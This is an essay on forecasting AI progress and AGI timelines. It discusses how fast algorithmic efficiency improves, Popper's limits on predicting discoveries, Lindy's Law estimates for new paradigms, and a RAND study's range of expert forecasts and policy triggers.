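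Researchers use two methods to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. In the first, they pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and compare how much compute those models used over time. Usually only a few models qualify, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

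The second method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and time together. It uses more of the data, but its results depend on the model's assumptions. Epoch AI's reviewer had assumed in one of his papers that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the rate look up to nine times too fast. Neither method properly captures gains in the later stages of training, because companies publish little about the compute they use there.

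It is also unclear what the number measures. Epoch AI now suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers filter their training text more carefully and pay billions of dollars for examples and practice problems. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the original.

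A gain like that raises the measured rate about thirtyfold for one model, but someone first has to train the large model. It makes an existing capability cheaper without making a new one possible. Forecasters need to know how much improved methods help at the frontier, so an estimate that includes distilled models may be too high for their purpose. Data chosen to suit a benchmark can also make the estimate too high if the improvement doesn't carry over to other work.

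Overall, the review's author guesses that the figure is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. He says his answer might change from day to day.

In a timeline model, this one number has to represent almost everything researchers don't know about future methods. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy explicitly assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up the current approach, not by discovering a new paradigm. A small improvement to an optimizer and an invention as important as the transformer both enter the formula as savings in compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to *Bio Anchors* because he expected a change of method that no such rate could represent. He also argued that if the current approach needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. According to *Astral Codex Ten*,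 no change of that size has happened, since reasoning models altered the trend in time horizons but their effect was too small to matter on a scale of twelve powers of ten.

The formula can also represent a case where researchers stop finding better methods. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year until 2030 and then stops improving, while chips keep getting cheaper. The simplified calculation then gives 2049 instead of 2034. If the gains depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest, algorithmic progress could slow when spending does. The two growth rates would then fall together, though they are separate in the formula.

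## How uncertainty about methods should change confidence

Every timeline model includes a rate at which researchers will improve their methods, which is a guess about discoveries nobody has made yet. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot scientifically predict the growth of their own knowledge. If his argument applies to the pace of discovery as well as its content, nobody can responsibly predict when AI capabilities will plateau or jump.

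### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* by naimisha_forest quotes Popper's argument against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, that no scientific theory of history can support such predictions, and that historicism therefore fails.

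The argument depends mostly on the claim about knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A University of Turku (2020) blog post illustrates it with physics. A person who predicted general relativity in 1901 would have had to know Einstein's field equations to say exactly what they were predicting, but then they would already have made the discovery.

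Nobody could have described the transformer in 2010 without inventing it, but a forecast of capability doesn't have to describe a method. Someone can predict that a model will pass a given test by 2028 with no idea how, much as some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the television example, but objects on other grounds to Popper's claim that we can't predict future knowledge. By definition, we don't yet have the knowledge people will acquire later, but the article argues that this doesn't prove there will be any such knowledge, or stop anyone from correctly predicting what people will come to accept.

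Some discoveries are also easier to foresee than others. Clauset (2021) arranges 17 major discoveries from unexpected, such as antibiotics, to expected, such as gravitational waves and the structure of DNA. Physicists knew what a gravitational wave would be long before they detected one, so they could work out how sensitive a detector had to be.

Popper's argument therefore applies mainly to predicting what will be discovered, but it also affects predictions of when. To say how long a discovery will take, a forecaster has to know how hard it is, and researchers often learn that only by making it. In 1961, researchers knew that extra layers would overcome the perceptron's limits, but not that a good way to train those layers would take 25 years to catch on. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because there are many houses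 and most fires are independent. Methods as important as the transformer are too rare for forecasters to estimate their rate as reliably.

Popper also made an argument about trends, which matters more for AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict unconditionally that an eclipse will occur on a certain day because they also know that the conditions hold. They can do this far ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Society isn't like that, and a social trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

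The forecast "Time horizons will double every seven months until 2030" extends a trend without stating the conditions it depends on. The conditional version is that horizons will keep doubling at that pace if computing power keeps growing and researchers keep finding improvements as they have before. Nobody can confirm in advance that researchers will. A forecast of a plateau is also conditional, because it assumes that nobody will find a good enough replacement for current methods in time. Popper's argument about trends therefore counts equally against confident forecasts of continued growth and of a plateau.

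In the preface that naimisha_forest quotes, Karl Popper allows social predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He rules out only predictions that depend on how knowledge will grow. A forecaster can stay within this limit by stating the conditions and giving a probability that they will hold.

### What a wider forecast does

Suppose a forecaster expects some AI milestone around 2035 and represents the uncertainty with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation, s, measures how spread out the possible dates are. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre. The forecaster then decides that nobody understands future methods well enough to justify a standard deviation of 5 years and doubles it to 10:

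| Date of arrival | Standard deviation of 5 years | Standard deviation of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 16% | 31% |
| 2030 to 2045 | 82% | 53% |
| After 2045 | 2% | 16% |

Early and late arrival both become more likely. With m as the centre of the curve, the chance of arrival before a date T is

P = Φ((T − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. As s grows, the fraction in the brackets shrinks towards zero and P moves towards 50%. Extra uncertainty therefore lowers the probability of arrival by T if it was above 50%, and raises it if it was below. An enthusiast who was 90% sure of arrival before 2030 should become less sure, while a sceptic who gave it 2% should become more sure.

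The bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years puts 21% of the probability before 2027, even though the milestone hasn't arrived. If the forecaster discards that part and rescales the rest, the chance of arrival before 2030 is only 12%, barely more than the 11% that the narrower curve gives after the same correction. The chance of arrival after 2045 rises to 20%, and the median moves to late 2037. Widening a bell curve without removing the probability it puts in the past therefore exaggerates the chance of an early arrival.

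Using a probability distribution for the waiting time avoids this. Suppose the median wait is eight years from the start of 2027, and the logarithm of the wait is normally distributed. Doubling the standard deviation of that logarithm from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of arrival before 2030 from 2.5% to 16%, and after 2045 from 5% to 21%. Very early and very late arrival both become more likely if the median stays the same, but the main disagreement is about whether it should stay the same.

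### The case for doubting both claims equally

On one view, uncertainty about methods gives no reason to move the median either way, so claims of a plateau and of rapid advance should lose the same amount of confidence. To be sure of a plateau, a person would have to know that nobody will find a good enough new method. To be sure of rapid advance, they would have to know that somebody will. The argument fits a warning by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. They say that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity and cannot predict either breakthroughs or plateaus. (Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised.)

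Lowering confidence in both extremes is a good rule when listening to two people who are each certain of opposite outcomes. It works less well for a single forecaster, whose probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives 60% to rapid advance by 2030, 30% to slower growth and 10% to a plateau. If they lower both extremes, they have to raise slower growth, which is also a prediction that needs evidence. If they instead decide that they know nothing and give each outcome a third, their probability of a plateau rises from 10% to about 33%.

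A forecaster who has no idea which method will come next may still have some evidence, from past methods, of how often new ones arrive.

### The case for a steady trend

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses that evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if language models can never become AGI, because the overall trend may outlast any one method. He is replying to people who cite the limits of language models as proof that AGI is far away.

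On his account, laboratories have little reason to risk money on new approaches while scaling up the current one still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had. Scaling would then resume from about where it had stopped. Extrapolating the present trend would still give the best forecast, although the method in use by the end of the forecast period would be different.

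Many independent attempts can make success likely even if each one will probably fail. If 20 groups each have a 10% chance of finding a successor to current AI learning methods, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An outsider could then be fairly sure that a successor will appear while having almost no idea who will find it. But if all 20 groups depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail.

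Expectations can also steady a trend. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips improve steadily. The semiconductor industry made it a shared plan, and companies spent what they had to to keep pace with it. AI laboratories that plan for the next model to be much better may likewise spend more, or search harder, when an approach disappoints.

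Switching methods would probably go less smoothly than Alexander suggests. If laboratories neglect new approaches until they need them, the available proposals will be immature. Researchers will have spent years learning to tune transformers and perhaps weeks on the alternative. DeepSeek's failed attempts at reinforcement learning in small models also show that a good method can look useless until someone runs it at the right scale. Large computers shorten the work of tuning and testing a new method but don't eliminate it.

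He responds to the problem of delay by arguing that most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into building bigger models, which laboratories can now train immediately. This is partly right, but his own list of landmark discoveries includes the use of human feedback, which he dates to 2022, so some of those years went into finding another idea that ChatGPT needed.

The successor may also never come. In the airspeed example from his earlier essay, the record stopped rising because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop something better. Investors have strong reasons to fund AI now, but a few years of disappointing results might weaken those reasons, which could prolong the pause.

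Many independent improvements would produce a smoother trend than a few large ones. If 100 equal contributions each vary by half their usual size, their total varies by only about 5%. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that two changes accounted for most of the gain in language-model efficiency up to 2023. If progress usually depends on so few changes, averaging does little to smooth the trend or make it easier to forecast.

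### The case for doubting rapid advance more

The opposing argument is that the trend was steady only because large discoveries arrived in time. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees more of them. Sutskever's claim that the field has returned to an age of research and Marcus's claim that language models need new techniques also suggest that progress depends on new discoveries.

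On this view, uncertainty about methods should lower forecasters' confidence in rapid advance more than in a plateau, because rapid advance requires more things to go right. Suppose that keeping up the pace for ten years takes three new methods, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving in time. The chance of getting all three in time is 0.8³, or 51%. A forecaster who only extrapolates the past trend will miss this, because the trend doesn't show how easily the methods that succeeded might have failed.

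AI systems might supply the missing ideas themselves, but Sarma and colleagues describe a version of the sceptical position that rules this out. If current systems cannot make the conceptual leap to a better architecture, people will have to make it, however much code the systems write.

The calculation with three methods counts against a leap more than against a plateau only because it assumes that one missed breakthrough ends progress. A missed breakthrough could instead delay progress by a year or two. A lasting plateau also requires a series of events, because every attempt to end it has to fail. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a way forward, the chance that they fail for ten years in a row is 35%. A stall in 2028 requires only one failure, so it is more likely than a plateau that lasts from 2028 to 2038.

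The number of breakthroughs a forecast requires also depends partly on how people describe progress. In hindsight, people can call reasoning models a breakthrough, but many of the elements already existed in 2024, and a forecaster then might have counted them as ordinary improvements. Saying that a trend needs three breakthroughs may therefore mean little more than that it needs ten years of successful research.

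Which argument deserves more weight depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Over the next year, most progress can come from methods that laboratories already use, so doubts about undiscovered methods should hardly change a forecast. By 2036, the leading systems may depend on several methods that nobody has thought of yet, so those doubts should account for much of the forecast's uncertainty. For a forecast that far ahead, Ge and colleagues' point is a good reason to lower the estimated probability of ten years of uninterrupted exponential growth, but not as good a reason to expect ten years with little growth.

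### A rule for trends nobody understands

Alexander tries to put numbers on this with what he calls Lindy's Law. If a trend is a years old and a forecaster knows nothing else about it, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is

P = a / (a + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, f, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, its whole life is a/f years. It will last at least t more years if a/f is at least a + t, which means that f is at most a/(a + t). Because f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is a/(a + t).

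In Alexander's example, a walker passes a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. The formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within an hour if the last one was 10 minutes ago, and a chance of about one in 900 million if it was 100,000 years ago.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay about sigmoids, Scott Alexander applies the rule to the seven-year trend of growth in AI capabilities since 2019. The trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending sooner. The median time remaining is seven years. Alexander calls this the average, but the rule has no finite average because it makes very long durations too likely. For example, it gives a 10% chance that the trend will last at least another 63 years.

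He uses the same formula to estimate when a successor to the transformer will arrive. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important new paradigm within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. The chance of an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a discovery of that size should take the late 2020s and early 2030s seriously.

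### Problems with the rule

The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that starting in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance that it ends within two years falls to about 12%. If the trend is instead the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, the chance is 50%. These figures describe different trends, and the faster growth could end with a return to the earlier seven-month doubling time, which few people would call a plateau.

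The rule also doesn't predict what happens when a trend ends. Alexander describes it as a way to predict when a trend will change shape, and AI progress could change shape by speeding up. His 22% is therefore the combined chance of a slowdown, a plateau and an acceleration, so a sceptic can't use all of it as the probability of a plateau.

Forecasters who know something about the process shouldn't rely on the formula alone. It would give a healthy seven-year-old a 22% chance of dying within two years. For AI, forecasters know a fair amount about the inputs. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for leading models has grown four to six times a year since 2010. Seven more years at the lower rate would multiply it by about 16,000. If chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $1.6 trillion at the end. Capabilities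 could keep rising without that much compute if methods improved faster, but forecasters shouldn't give the input trend an even chance of lasting seven more years just because it has lasted so far.

Text is limited too. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text written by people. Alexander recognises such limits and offers the rule only for cases of true ignorance. He also notes that researchers keep finding ways around data shortages, but he doesn't say how long this will continue. The rule is more useful for estimating that than for estimating the supply of electricity or money.

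For new paradigms, the result depends on which discoveries count. Alexander's own list gives very different answers:

| Most recent comparable advance | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and longer reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 60% |
| Human feedback and chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 43% |
| Transformers and language models, 2017 | 9 years | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16% |
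| Multi-layer perceptrons, 1967 | 59 years | 5% |

A sceptic who thinks AGI needs something as different from today's systems as deep learning was from its predecessors should use a lower row than one who thinks it needs an improvement the size of reasoning models. Alexander's list also leaves out backpropagation, which became popular in 1986. A forecaster who used the rule in 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected an even chance of another landmark by 1973, but the next one on the list came in 2010.

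He considers the objection that later discoveries are harder because researchers make the easy ones first. He argues that the number of researchers usually grows too, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers unusually quickly, and AI systems may soon contribute to the research, so he expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule implies. This may be right, but it depends on judging that growth in research effort will outweigh the increasing difficulty of discoveries, and the rule provides no basis for that judgement.

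### How much the next method changes the odds

Even a rough version of the rule can show what follows from doubting current methods. Let p be the probability that current methods are enough to reach some goal, such as AGI, within five years. If they aren't, the field needs a new method as important as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026. The rule gives a 5/14, or 36%, chance that one arrives in time. The total is

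P = p + (1 − p) × 5/14

If p, the chance that current methods reach the goal, is 30%, the total chance of reaching it is about 55%. If a sceptic lowers p to 10%, the total is still about 42%. Cutting p by two-thirds reduces the total by less than a quarter because new methods could also reach the goal.

The calculation makes a very generous assumption, that the new method is enough as soon as it arrives. A paper that introduces a better architecture isn't a finished system, and the new method may turn out to have limits of its own. Changing this assumption has a large effect:

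| Assumption about the new method | Total if p is 30% | Total if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It is enough at once | 55% | 42% |
| It is enough after two years of development | 48% | 33% |
| It is enough at once, but only half the time | 43% | 26% |
| It takes two years and is enough half the time | 39% | 21% |

If the delay were five years, about as long as the transformer took to lead to ChatGPT, a new method couldn't help within the period, and the total would fall back to p. Alexander and a sceptic could therefore agree completely about language models but give very different estimates because they disagree about how quickly laboratories can exploit a discovery. The delay is easier to study than the date of the discovery, since there are records of how long earlier methods took to spread and what slowed them.

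The sceptic's total in the last row is about half what it was in the first, but still about twice p. A sceptic who is 95% sure that current methods will fail can be 95% sure that the goal is more than five years away only if they also think a replacement is very unlikely to arrive and work in time.

### Uncertainty is neither safety nor danger

The need for an unknown discovery is, by itself, little evidence of how long the wait will be. People often assume that something won't happen soon because nobody knows when it will, as in the reasoning Alexander criticises. But someone who doesn't know whether a bus comes every five minutes or every hour can't conclude that the wait will be long.

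The opposite of the sceptic's mistake is to treat a possibility as a forecast. "Nobody can rule out AGI by 2028" is compatible with a probability of 2%, so it doesn't justify "we should expect AGI by 2028." It is also a mistake to assume that a trend will continue because critics can't say what will stop it. Alexander says that people who think the trend will never reach some dangerous level must either produce a model of AI progress or explain why they reject his rule. This is a fair demand, but people who say the trend will reach that level by a certain date should have to meet it too. His rule gives a 42% chance that a seven-year trend changes within five years, so it doesn't support much confidence in either direction.

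How likely something is and whether to prepare for it are separate questions. Preparation is worth its cost, C, if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the event, L is the loss it would cause and r is the share of the loss that preparation would prevent. Suppose the loss is 100 units and preparation would prevent a fifth of it. Preparation that costs 1 unit is worthwhile if p is above 5%, and preparation that costs 4 units only if p is above 20%. A government that believes p is somewhere between 8% and 15% can settle both questions without a better forecast.

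Sarma and colleagues set out the arguments about preparing for AGI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, early spending on technical staff and on ways to evaluate AI systems would still have been useful. But this comparison can justify almost any precaution if the possible catastrophe is large enough. Precautions also have downsides, such as rules that favour large companies over new ones, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody pursues. These belong in C in the formula, and people who consider only L will miss them.

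### The range that planners use

RAND's study sorts experts by what they believe about current methods and how far ahead they place AGI:

| View of current methods | Expected arrival of AGI |
|---|---|
| Enough, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| A sound basis, but in need of some new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Fundamentally limited | 2050s or later |

Disagreement about methods therefore spreads the forecasts over at least two decades. Each row describes a fairly definite view, so someone who can't choose between them has to divide their probability among all three. Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging such forecasts as if they were data points, because an average hides the assumption on which they differ.

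Definitions can widen the range even more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. No theory about learning methods explains the 69-year gap between such similar milestones, although some of it could reflect the time businesses take to adopt a technology. In a similar survey only a year earlier, the median date for outperforming people was 2060.

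The study finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and treats this agreement as a fairly robust signal. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the forecasters all saw the same AI models come out. If those releases made AGI look closer than it is, all three kinds of forecast would be too early. The study also warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

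Given this range, Sarma and colleagues recommend separating measures that are useful on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. Governments need people who can evaluate AI systems whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and whichever method produces it. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if AGI is close, while leaving workers and employers to adjust gradually is reasonable mainly if they have a long time to do so.

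For measures that depend on timing, the study suggests agreeing in advance on what would prompt a review. Its examples are an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both describe capabilities without naming a method, so they would still apply if something replaced the transformer. But such triggers help only if enough time remains to act, and the study acknowledges that on the shortest timelines, people may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence arrives.
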